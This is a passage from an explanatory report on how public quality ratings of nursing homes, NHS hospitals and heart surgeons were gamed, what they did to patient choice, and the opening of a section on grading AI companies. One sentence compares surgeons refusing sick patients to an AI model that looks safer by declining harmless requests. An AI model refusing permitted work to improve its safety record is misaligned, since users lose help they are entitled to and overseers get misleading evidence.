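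CMS also used the daily records to add weekend staffing and staff turnover to the star ratings in 2022. It counts an employee as gone after 60 days without work, so a home can't improve its turnover figure by delaying the paperwork. A home gets one star for staffing if it submits no data, if it has four or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse, or if an audit finds large discrepancies. The penalty for missing data resembles Leapfrog's, except that nursing homes are required to report and already have the records. Few other self-reports, including AI developers' own test results, can be checked against records like payroll.

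Diagnoses are harder to check. CMS measures the share of long-term residents who take antipsychotic drugs, which some homes have used to keep people with dementia quiet. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a standard treatment. A home can therefore improve its score by adding a schizophrenia diagnosis to a resident's form, without changing any prescriptions. The antipsychotic measure is worth up to 150 points, compared with 100 for falls.

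CMS began auditing these diagnoses in January 2023. If auditors find inaccurate coding, the home gets one star for quality measures for six months, and CMS hides the home's antipsychotic figure for a year. The overall rating can fall by more than the one star CMS describes. For example, a home with three inspection stars, average staffing and five stars for quality measures has four stars overall. After a failed audit, it loses the star it gained for high quality measures and loses another for low ones, so it drops to two. Homes that admit to miscoding before the audit starts may get a milder penalty. These audits are better than any of the statistical studies at separating real diagnoses from those recorded for the home's benefit, because they compare the form with the resident's medical record.

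In January 2026 CMS rebuilt the antipsychotic measure to use Medicare and Medicaid bills as well as what homes report, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, a notice from AHCA/NCAL, the industry's main trade association. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* reports that the new measure wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia and that CMS corrected this in April. CMS said the correction had little effect on ratings.

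### Raising the bar for everyone

CMS also responds to rising scores by periodically raising the cutoffs for quality measure stars. Under a 2019 policy, each increase equals half of the average improvement in scores. The latest took effect on July 29, 2026, and reflects improvement between January 2025 and April 2026. Plante Moran's *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026), a consulting firm's note, warns that some homes may lose stars even though their performance hasn't declined.

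Raising the cutoff as scores rise keeps five stars from becoming meaningless, but it treats honest and dishonest gains alike. In October 2022 a home needed 1,523 points for five stars on quality measures. Suppose an honest home had 1,530, and the average score then rose by 40 points because other homes stopped recording falls. CMS would raise the cutoff by 20 points to 1,543, and the honest home would lose its fifth star for quality measures and possibly a star overall. A home that had gained 80 points by hiding its falls would still have gained 60 points relative to the cutoff.

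### Has reporting improved?

The two national studies of falls allow a rough comparison over time.

| Serious falls that homes didn't report | 2011–2015 (Sanghavi and colleagues) | 2022–2023 (HHS OIG) |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 42.5% | 43% |
| Long stays | 37.1% | 27% |
| Short stays | 52.8% | 54% |

Reporting may have improved for long-term residents, whose falls count toward the stars, even though the total barely moved. Short-stay residents made up about a third of the falls in the earlier study and a clear majority of the residents in the later one, which pushed the total back up. The improvement is uncertain because the studies defined long and short stays differently, and only the earlier one required residents to return to the same home. Even if reporting did improve, homes still leave out more than a quarter of the falls that matter most for their ratings.

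The HHS inspector general recommended that CMS make the falls data accurate and look for similar fixes to other measures. CMS accepted both recommendations, but the inspector general still lists them as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027. CMS has started a program that audits selected homes' medical records, beginning with data from October 2024. It also plans to tie payments to the falls measure, which will give homes another reason not to report falls.

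A falls measure that uses hospital bills is in development, and in 2025 CMS's expert panel split evenly between two versions. One would add falls that the home recorded as minor but the hospital billed as a major injury. Judging by the 2011–2015 figures for white long-term residents, this would recover at most about half of the missing falls. The other version would also count falls that appear only in the bills, so a home could no longer lower its rate by not recording a fall.

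## England's hospital star ratings, 2001 to 2005: targets, penalties and gaming

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave every hospital trust in England an annual rating of zero to three stars. A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). The government later rated ambulance services and other local NHS bodies too, about 600 organizations in all. A hospital's chief executive could lose their job over a bad rating, whereas a nursing home that loses a star mainly loses income.

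Each rating drew on about 50 measures, but a few "key targets", above all limits on waiting times, mattered most. A trust that failed key targets risked getting zero stars, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). Three stars could bring "earned autonomy", which meant less central control and the freedom to keep certain surpluses. The government also cut the limit on waits for planned admissions in steps, from 18 months by March 2001 to nine months by March 2004 and six by the end of 2005.

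Reported performance improved enormously:

| Key target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits over four hours | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) |
| Ambulance trusts that reached over 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 (year to March 2005) |
| Patients waiting over 12 months for admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) |

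### Wales and Scotland as a comparison

NHS spending was also rising, so these figures alone don't show that the stars worked. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had run their own health policies since 1999, and none adopted star ratings.

Ambulance services in all the UK countries had the same eight-minute response target, but only England made it part of a star rating, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009). In Wales, the share of calls reached within eight minutes stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. In England, even the worst of the 17 trusts with comparable data reached 71% in the year to March 2005.

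Hospital waits also diverged. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for admission, while 16% of patients on the Welsh list and 22% in Northern Ireland were. Over the next two years, reported waits fell sharply in Wales and Northern Ireland too. Bevan and Hood suggest that England's public ratings put pressure on its neighbors. The fall could also mean that a health service can cut long waits without star ratings.

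The most careful comparison is with Scotland. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The researchers compared the share of patients on the waiting list in each country who had waited more than six, nine and 12 months, using quarterly figures from before and after the policy began in 2000. Subtracting one country's change from the other's removes anything that changed equally in both.

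Scotland's published figures were a poor basis for comparison. They left out patients who had postponed treatment and those whom doctors considered a low priority, among others. In December 2002 these exceptions made up 28% of the Scottish list. Scotland had almost no waits over 12 months when they were excluded, but the share of waits over 12 months averaged nearly 12% over the whole period when they were included. The researchers therefore ran the comparison three times, once without the exceptions, once with them, and once with hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check the targets.

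| Waits longer than | Published lists | Lists with Scottish exceptions | Discharge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −6.1 points | −9.3 points | −6.6 points |
| 9 months | −4.1 points | −7.4 points | −4.6 points |
| 12 months | −2.6 points | −5.1 points | −3.1 points |

Each figure is the change in England relative to Scotland, in percentage points. The smaller estimates amount to a drop of about 20% in waits over six months and about 60% in waits over 12 months. Propper and colleagues valued the time saved at £58 million a year, or about 0.1% of the NHS budget. This estimate is low because it leaves out any benefit to patients who waited less than six months.

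This is good evidence that English policy shortened long waits, but the size of the effect is less certain. Adjusting for the number of NHS staff per person shrank the estimates based on published lists by between a third and a half, though this correction may be too large if hospitals hired staff to meet the targets. The study also covers only two countries, and many patients on a list in one quarter are still there in the next, so its 48 data points are not all independent evidence.

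The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the star ratings. England introduced tougher targets, penalties for managers and a focus on individual hospitals together, and the researchers say they can't tell which of these made the difference. *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care*, a report by the King's Fund, a health think tank, likewise links the shorter waits of the 2000s to several measures, including a larger supply of care.

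### Two assumptions behind the targets

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets rests on the assumptions that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole and that the people under pressure won't game the scheme much.

The first assumption would be a problem even if everyone were honest. Some measures, such as waiting times, can be read more or less directly. Many others are what Bevan and Hood, borrowing a phrase, call "tin openers". A high death rate, for example, is a reason to investigate a hospital but doesn't show that its care is bad. There are no usable data for much of clinical quality. A trust could therefore have three stars and a terrible clinical service, or no stars and an excellent one. Research by Rowan and others, cited in the article, found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult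 intensive care.

Hospitals can also improve the care that is measured at the expense of other care. Eye clinics in Bristol met the target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood sort health care providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they do. A target scheme can work if most people belong to the first two types and stay there. But suppose one ambulance manager truthfully reports reaching 74% of urgent calls in time, just missing the target, and gets into trouble, while another changes a few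 records, reports 76% and gets praise. Other honest managers will notice, and some may start changing their records too.

Targets can also discourage improvement among people who never falsify anything. If the government bases next year's target on this year's results, a manager who does well will face a harder one. Soviet factory directors knew this, and the economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise one "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A single national target avoids that problem but gives managers who have already met it no reason to do better, and they may let their performance slip back toward it.

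### How trusts met the targets

The ambulance records contain the clearest evidence of gaming. Response times normally form a curve that falls gradually, with somewhat fewer calls answered in the ninth minute than in the eighth. In some trusts' records, inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement instead found a spike at eight minutes. Faster ambulances would shift the whole curve, so the spike strongly suggests that someone changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

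Trusts could also improve their figures without changing any times. The share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules didn't make clear when the clock started. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would help more patients within eight minutes but leave rural patients waiting longer.

Waiting times in emergency departments bunched at the four-hour limit, though much less sharply than ambulance response times did at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The time spent outside didn't count towards the target, but holding ambulances there could leave other seriously ill people waiting for one. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients who needed admission,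 and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured emergency waiting times. Patients did get faster emergency care in those weeks, so the figures could be accurate but a poor guide to the rest of the year. A nursing home that hired more nurses for its inspection did much the same.

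In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following incorrect procedures made some of the adjustments, but others appeared deliberate. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

### How much of the improvement was real?

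Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the amount of gaming is unknown. Bevan and Hood report that between 7% and 33% of organizations were caught gaming, depending on the investigation. But patients and hospital records provide some checks on the official figures.

In a patient survey for 2002–03, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. By then, official figures showed nearly all trusts meeting that limit for at least 90% of patients. Two years later, the survey figure was 77% and the official one was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that should affect both surveys about equally, so the rise of eight points suggests that patients did get faster care. The remaining gap of 19 points suggests that the official figures overstated how fast it was.

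For planned admissions, a hospital could suspend patients from its waiting list, for example because they weren't medically ready, and the official count then left out the time they spent suspended. Discharge records counted the whole wait. The share of English patients waiting more than 12 months fell to zero in the official lists but never went below 2.4% in the discharge records. Both sources still show a similar improvement relative to Scotland, so creative record-keeping can't explain most of it.

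A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for damage elsewhere. It found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and that hospitals treated more planned patients, with no apparent fall in emergency care or in measured quality of care. Hospitals had removed some patients from waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, but the study found no sign that this had harmed patients' health. These national averages suggest that the targets did not damage hospital care as a whole, but they could easily miss 25 people losing their sight in one city.

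In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answers no, because the targets brought real improvements in care. Bevan had helped develop the star ratings and so had some stake in the answer. Gubb (2009), of the think tank Civitas, disagrees, arguing that the NHS's worst problems are poor communication, leadership and teamwork, and that targets made them worse. The waiting time studies can't settle that complaint because they didn't measure teamwork, but they do make it hard to argue that the targets achieved nothing for patients.

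Bevan and Hood didn't want to abolish targets either. They proposed having an independent body audit the data and making it less certain how the government would assess performance. A rater can add this uncertainty without repeating the problem with Medicare's old hospital stars, which drew complaints because hospitals couldn't predict them. It can announce the standard and the weights in advance and choose at random which weeks to measure, so that a hospital would know what to improve but not when to bring in extra nurses.

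### The same hospitals under other rules

Even with honest data, there would still have been the problem of how to combine the measures. In *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005) built a composite score from the performance measures of 117 English hospitals. They separated the differences that hospitals could control from random variation, then ran simulations to test how stable the ranking was. Random variation alone made the scores quite uncertain. Subtle changes to the weights or to the rules for combining measures moved some hospitals by 50 places or more, almost half the league table.

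That is the most extreme result, and it comes from the researchers' own index rather than the government's stars. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2006), in *Public services*, then studied the stars themselves and similar ratings of local councils, and again found that the builder's choices could significantly change the score. Medicare's stars later proved just as sensitive. England's reliance on a few key targets made it clear what a trust had to do to avoid zero stars, but it also made it clear to managers exactly which figures to manipulate.

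### After the stars

The government published the last star ratings in July 2005 but kept many of the targets. Bevan and Hood worried that the replacement system would rely more on trusts' own assessments and on statistics, and less on site visits, which had uncovered some of the gaming. The Care Quality Commission, today's inspectorate, later introduced ratings of outstanding, good, requires improvement and inadequate. Inspectors can notice a badly run ward that no target covers, but patients may still not learn of it from a single rating for the whole hospital.

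Public league tables returned in September 2025. NHS England, which oversees the health service, ranks hospital, ambulance, and mental health and community trusts in separate tables and updates them every quarter. Trusts get scores from 1 (best) to 4 on measures of waiting times, quality of care, safety, staffing and finances, and their average score largely determines which of four segments they belong to. A trust with a budget deficit can't be placed higher than the third segment, however good its care is. A patient who sees a trust in the third segment could easily mistake a financial problem for a medical one. Medicare has a similar cap, but for hospitals with poor safety rather than deficits.

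Wes Streeting, the health secretary who introduced the tables, argued that patients and taxpayers have a right to know how their local services are doing. As in 2001, the best trusts get more freedom, and poor results can affect senior managers' pay. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, doubted that the tables could yet identify the best trusts accurately. Specialist hospitals took the top three places in the first hospital table, led by Moorfields, an eye hospital in London. A general hospital with a full emergency department may never match Moorfields' scores because it treats such different patients.

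## Effects on patients: who chooses by ratings, and who is turned away

England's star ratings put pressure directly on hospital managers. American ratings are supposed to work through patients, who choose the better hospitals and so give the others a reason to improve. But DeAngelis (2016), a former editor of the medical journal JAMA, writes that many patients go where their doctor can admit patients, or rely on friends' advice or a hospital's general reputation. In a national survey in 2000, 12% of people said that press ratings or recommendations would strongly influence their choice of hospital.

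According to a literature review in *Hospital Choice for Cataract Treatments*, studies of patients' actual hospital choices tend to find that quality has a small positive effect, though some find a weak effect or none.

### New York's warnings and a magazine's rankings

New York State has collected records of every heart bypass operation since the late 1980s. Hospitals report whether the patient died and which of about 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, the patient had beforehand. The state uses these conditions to predict deaths, and every 12 to 18 months it names the hospitals whose death rates are significantly above or below average.

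*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) tracks monthly patient numbers at New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after its first high-mortality warning, a hospital performed 4.9 fewer bypass operations a month, about 10% of an average hospital's volume. The estimates for later years are also negative but not statistically significant. Hospitals that the state praised for low mortality saw no clear gain, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fair-sized one.

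At hospitals with warnings, low-risk operations fell by 5.4 a month, while the number of high-risk operations barely changed. At a hospital of average size, that would raise the share of high-risk patients from about 25% to 30%. So the sickest patients, who had the most to lose, stayed with the hospitals that had the worst records, perhaps because they often need surgery too soon to compare hospitals.

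The figures don't show who made these decisions. Patients or their cardiologists may have avoided the hospitals, or surgeons there may have operated less. Other research on New York is divided. *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities* (2005) compares 1991 with 1992, when the state first published results for individual surgeons, and concludes that publication influenced the choice of surgeon and made experience and price matter less. Jha and Epstein, however, found in 2006 that the reports hadn't changed hospitals' market shares.

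In *Reacting to Rankings*, Pope (2008) studied U.S. News specialty rankings using records of Medicare patients in California and at a sample of hospitals elsewhere. When a hospital rose one place in a specialty, it treated about 0.9% more nonemergency patients in that specialty. Hospitals moved 5.5 places in an average year, so the typical change was about 5%, or six patients per specialty over half a year. When a hospital rose one place within its state, the number of these patients rose by 6.8%.

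Several checks make it unlikely that hospitals' ranks and patient numbers rose together only because of some other change, such as a new cancer wing. Changes in rank had no significant effect on the number of emergency patients, who rarely get to choose their hospital. The following year's rank, which depends on data already one to three years old when it appears, also didn't predict current patient numbers.

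Pope also controlled for the quality score that U.S. News printed beside each rank, and the effect of rank remained. In 1998, for example, UCSF's digestive care fell from sixth place to eighth, just below UCLA's, because its score dropped. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount, but their ranks stayed the same. If patients had been responding to quality, both kinds of change would have had the same effect. Readers apparently looked at the rank and ignored the more precise number next to it.

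A hospital's U.S. News rank contained little information about patients' survival. In 2000, reputation among doctors explained over 95% of the variation in scores and death rates explained less than 1%, although U.S. News said that reputation, death rates and other hospital data each made up a third of the score. Pope estimates that the rankings led more than 15,000 Medicare patients to switch hospitals between 1993 and 2004. These patients went to hospitals with better reputations, but we don't know whether they got better care.

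### The same data, with and without stars

Nursing homes offer a better test of whether a summary affects people's choices more than the details do. CMS put inspection results online in 1998, staffing levels in 2000 and clinical measures such as pressure ulcers in 2002, but it didn't combine them into star ratings until December 2008. One study of the 2002 release found no meaningful effect on which homes people went to, and another found a small one.

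*Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (Werner, Konetzka and Polsky, 2016) compared people's choices of nursing home before and after star ratings appeared. For the earlier period, the researchers calculated the rating each home would have had. One-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share after the stars appeared, and five-star homes gained more than 6%. However, every home in the country got its stars at the same time, so the researchers had no unrated homes for comparison, and something else that changed around 2008 could account for part of the shift.

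*Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) used a regression discontinuity design to get around this problem. A home's stars depend mainly on how its inspection score ranks within its state, so a home just above a cutoff has one more star than a home just below it, even though the two are nearly the same. The study compared admissions at homes within three percentile points of each cutoff, six months after the stars appeared. The main results cover homes whose staffing and quality measures had not changed their overall rating.

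| Extra star | Change in admissions, all these homes | Homes less than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars instead of one | No clear change | −3.1% |
| Three instead of two | +3.6% | +7.1% |
| Four instead of three | +4.7% | +4.9% |
| Five instead of four | +2.1% | +4.5% |

For a home with 180 admissions a year, going from three stars to four brought in about nine more people. This is good evidence that the stars themselves had an effect, because the inspection results behind them had been public for years. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gains shrank to between 1% and 2% when the researchers included homes whose other scores had changed their rating, and mostly disappeared when the comparison extended to six percentile points around each cutoff.

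The design works because homes on either side of a cutoff are nearly identical, so families who picked the one with the extra star gained almost nothing in inspection quality. Families may still benefit from the ratings when choosing between homes several stars apart, but this design can't measure that.

The two studies seem to disagree about the bottom of the scale. One found that one-star homes lost market share, and the other found that a second star attracted no additional residents. Both findings can be true if families avoiding one-star homes also avoided two-star homes. Perraillon and colleagues suggest this explanation for residents who pay for their own care, though they can't confirm it with their data.

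### What people say a star is worth

Researchers have also asked people what they would give up for a better Medicare hospital star rating. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* (Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch, 2023) gives a figure of $1,698 per star, which is easy to misread. It comes from a March 2022 survey of 1,025 people with Medicare. Each made nine choices between two invented hospitals, which differed in distance, out-of-pocket cost, and stars for clinical outcomes, patient experience, safety and efficiency.

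On average, people would pay $1,698 more for one extra star on clinical outcomes, $691 for one on patient experience, $615 for safety and $218 for efficiency. The survey had no overall star rating, so these amounts don't show what people would pay for an extra overall star.

Nobody in the survey had to pay these amounts. The estimates also go well beyond what the questions covered, implying that people would travel 695 miles farther for five-star clinical outcomes than for one-star outcomes, although no hospital in the survey was more than 200 miles away. *The effects of hospital safety scores, total price, out-of-pocket cost* (Duke, Smith and Lynch, 2017) found similarly strong preferences using Leapfrog's grades, with people choosing quality over cost in almost every hypothetical scenario. The gains of a few percent in actual admissions are a better guide to how people behave.

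The pattern in the 2022 survey is more believable than the amounts. Respondents valued going from one star to four on clinical outcomes at about $5,400, or $1,800 a star, but the fifth star added only $300. People seem to care more about avoiding a bad hospital than about finding the best one, which fits what happened in New York.

### Patients with little choice

According to *Should Complex Cancer Patients Requiring High-Risk Surgery Shoot for the Stars?* (Dossa and Baxter, 2020), CMS recommends its hospital stars as a "starting point" for patients who aren't facing an emergency. But about 65% of the Medicare patients in Pope's sample were emergency cases, which that recommendation doesn't cover.

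Insurance also restricts choice. Traditional Medicare lets patients use most hospitals, while private plans and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, often limit which hospitals patients can use. For patients with private insurance or Medicaid, the effect of a change in rank was about 30% smaller and only marginally significant.

In nursing homes, an extra star at the two upper cutoffs attracted more residents only in counties with many competing homes. A family can't choose a home with no free bed, and in 2008 almost a third of five-star homes were more than 95% full. Medicaid paid for about 66% of residents in one-star homes and 55% in five-star homes. Perraillon and colleagues suggest that these residents may have less access to online ratings, and that families choosing among the lowest-rated homes may care more about being close by. Even accurate ratings could therefore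 widen the gap between people who can act on them and people who can't.

Families who have a choice still get limited help from public reporting websites. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, a review of American and British sites, found that users can't judge how trustworthy the information is and that it often doesn't cover what they care about.

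### A general grade and a particular illness

Even patients who are free to choose a hospital usually want to know something narrower than its overall quality. Hu and Nerenz (2021), in *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice*, tested how useful Medicare's February 2019 star ratings are for such questions. Both work for a hospital system that Medicare rates, and both took part in the earlier study that found four dimensions in the safety domain.

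Hu and Nerenz first looked at how far apart hospitals' scores were. A hospital as good as the country's best in each of the seven domains would have scored 3.01, and one as bad as the worst in each would have scored −3.50. Real hospitals ranged from −2.04 to 1.78. The median five-star hospital scored 0.73, closer to the average of −0.05 than to the highest actual score. They conclude that a patient who chooses by stars will probably end up with a hospital not much different from average.

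When hospitals' scores in different domains barely correlate, almost no hospital can be the best at everything, and average scores will bunch in the middle. The narrow range shows that hospitals are good at different things, so it goes a little too far to conclude that they are all much alike.

On a typical measure, 16% of five-star hospitals were in the worst quarter of hospitals nationally, and 12% of one-star hospitals were in the best quarter. If the stars were unrelated to the measure, both figures would be about 25%. The stars were therefore related to the measures used to calculate them, but not closely enough to be a reliable guide to any single one.

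The harder test used 45 measures from California and New York that were not part of the star ratings, such as death rates for particular conditions and infections after particular operations. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that the ratings correlated with only four of these measures. One was deaths after brain surgery in California, and the other three concerned a group of drug-resistant bacteria in New York.

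Before the correction there were 11 correlations, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Some comparisons included as few as 20 hospitals, so they could easily have missed weak relationships. Hu and Nerenz cite other studies in which hospitals with more stars had better results in cancer surgery and fewer serious complications after bowel surgery, but no fewer deaths after procedures to open blocked heart arteries. The stars are therefore a weak guide to most specific treatments, though probably still of some use.

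A simple formula shows how much a weak correlation limits the value of a general grade. If r is the correlation between hospitals' overall scores and their results for, say, knee replacement, then

expected knee result = r × overall score

with both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose r is 0.1. A patient who finds a hospital two standard deviations above average overall can expect knee results only 0.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, the same choice would bring a full standard deviation.

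Some highly rated hospitals don't offer the treatment a patient needs. *Comparison of Services Available in 5 Star and Non–5 Star Patient Experience* (2019), a research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine, concerns Medicare's separate stars for patient experience. Of the 119 hospitals with five stars, about 40% offered obstetric care, compared with 82% of the other hospitals. Only two of the five-star hospitals had a neonatal intensive care unit. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded specialty hospitals. A hospital that treats fewer kinds of patients may find it easier to please them.

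One possible remedy is to let patients weight the domains themselves. The trade publication RevCycleIntelligence reports that Medicare patients, on average, give 49% of the weight to clinical outcomes, 22% to safety, 21% to patient experience and 8% to efficiency. These averages could replace the weights officials choose, but a frail patient facing a major operation may not share them.

Personal weights also can't supply missing measures. Someone who needs a new knee could put all the weight on Medicare's safety domain, but only one of its eight measures is about hip and knee surgery. A separate rating for each condition or procedure, like those U.S. News publishes, fits the patient's question much better, but each rating rests on fewer cases and so depends more on chance. A website could show the specific result first when a hospital has treated enough patients, and use the general grade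 only when it hasn't.

### Why refusing a patient can pay

Ratings also affect which patients doctors accept. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon can turn a patient down. When risk adjustment is incomplete, published death rates give surgeons a reason to refuse high-risk patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 ordinary patients a year, each with a 2% risk of dying. Another 20 patients have diabetes and heart failure. Based on these diagnoses, the state's model predicts a 6% risk for each. The surgeon has examined them, knows their disease is unusually severe, and correctly puts the risk at 12%.

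| | Refuses the 20 | Accepts the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 | 220 |
| Deaths the model predicts | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Actual deaths, on average | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Ratio of actual to predicted | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Accepting the 20 patients makes the surgeon look 23% worse than average, even though the surgeon's skill hasn't changed. If 25% of these patients would die without the operation, refusing all 20 leads to an average of 2.6 more deaths than operating. Deaths among refused patients don't count against the surgeon, so refusing them can make the surgeon look better, much as an AI model can look safer by declining harmless requests.

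Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that surgeons can benefit from avoiding very sick patients even when the model's predictions are right on average. Outcomes for these patients vary more, and a run of bad luck can hurt a surgeon more than a run of good luck helps. Evidence from New York supports this, since hospitals lost patients after a warning but didn't clearly gain any after praise. Weak surgeons have another reason to prefer easy cases. If skill matters most for the sickest patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthy ones will have results close to those of the best surgeons.

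In a 1996 survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Healthier patients in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing hospitals' bypass death rates in December 1990, and Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these two states with changes in the rest of the country. Researchers later used the same method, called difference-in-differences, for England and Scotland.

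The study covered everyone over 65 who had a heart attack, as well as everyone who had a bypass. People with heart attacks usually go to the nearest hospital as an emergency, so hospitals can't easily choose them. If bypass patients became healthier before surgery, on average, while heart attack patients did not, a likely reason would be that hospitals were choosing healthier patients for bypasses.

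The researchers measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. From 1990 to 1994, that cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed the same elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. In the full analysis, the reports accounted for a drop of about 4% to 5% in bypass patients' prior-year costs.

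The share of heart attack patients in the two states who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the extra operations went to people who hadn't been in the hospital in the year before their heart attack. Patients who had been in the hospital that year, who were sicker, got no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Treatment also started later.

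The sicker group then did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points (the rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%), and their repeat heart attacks rose by just under half a point. Their one-year death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in another. The healthier group had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital costs rose for both groups.

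One good effect of the reports was that teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, treated a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients. But the researchers concluded that on balance the reports left patients worse off, at least in the first few years.

### Did the reports save lives?

Two more favorable studies, by Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell significantly after the reports began. But Ghali and colleagues found that the fall from 1990 to 1992 was not significantly different from the fall in Massachusetts, which had no report cards.

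When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, they too found an improvement. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states. They argue that deaths fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. A study can show whether patients as a whole benefited only if it also counts the patients whom surgeons turned away. Their analysis does, which is the strongest reason to take it seriously.

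Their estimate of the harm is less secure. In the sicker group, angioplasties fell by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points and bypasses hardly changed. Even if every patient who missed an angioplasty had later returned with heart failure, that wouldn't account for a two-point rise in readmissions. When the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbors, the sicker group had about three points fewer procedures and 1.5 points more readmissions for heart failure. Those figures are more consistent, but they still require half of the patients who missed a procedure to have been readmitted. Delays and changes in care that the records don't show may explain the rest. Because only two states published reports, something unrelated that happened there in the same years might also explain it.

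Some evidence also suggests that hospitals didn't abandon very sick patients. Cutler and colleagues found no drop in high-risk operations at the hospitals with warnings, which had the most reason to avoid such operations. Their finding doesn't contradict the larger study. They compared New York hospitals with one another after the reports had begun, so they wouldn't have seen a change if every hospital in the state had become more cautious. Another study found that more high-risk patients left New York for surgery after the reports appeared.

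The hospitals with warnings seem to have improved. Their risk-adjusted death rate had averaged 3.8%. In the year after the warning it fell by 1.2 percentage points, to about the state average, and it stayed lower for three years. Part of the drop was probably luck, since a hospital that gets a warning after an unusually bad year will tend to do better anyway. But the state gives warnings only for statistically significant differences, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

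An experiment in Wisconsin supports the idea that publicity makes hospitals try harder. Bevan and Hamblin describe how researchers rated 24 hospitals and publicized the results widely, while giving a second group of hospitals a private report and a third group no report. The publicly rated hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. Ratings may therefore do some good even when few patients switch hospitals.

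The evidence that surgeons turned toward healthier patients is strong because the records match the doctors' own answers. Some low-quality hospitals probably also improved. It is still uncertain whether the reports caused more deaths than they prevented, and the data end in 1994, too early to show whether weak surgeons eventually improved or stopped operating.

Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards cover everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. If a hospital's rating depends on all of its heart attack patients, refusing to operate on the sickest won't remove them from the figures. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness in the early 1990s, and the researchers found no consistent sign of selection there. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. But both states relied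 on less detailed billing data, so doctors may have paid less attention to the results.

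## Letter grades for AI companies: the AI Safety Index

Public grades for AI companies are much newer than those for hospitals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report card that began in November 2024. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. For this edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. As in American schools, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

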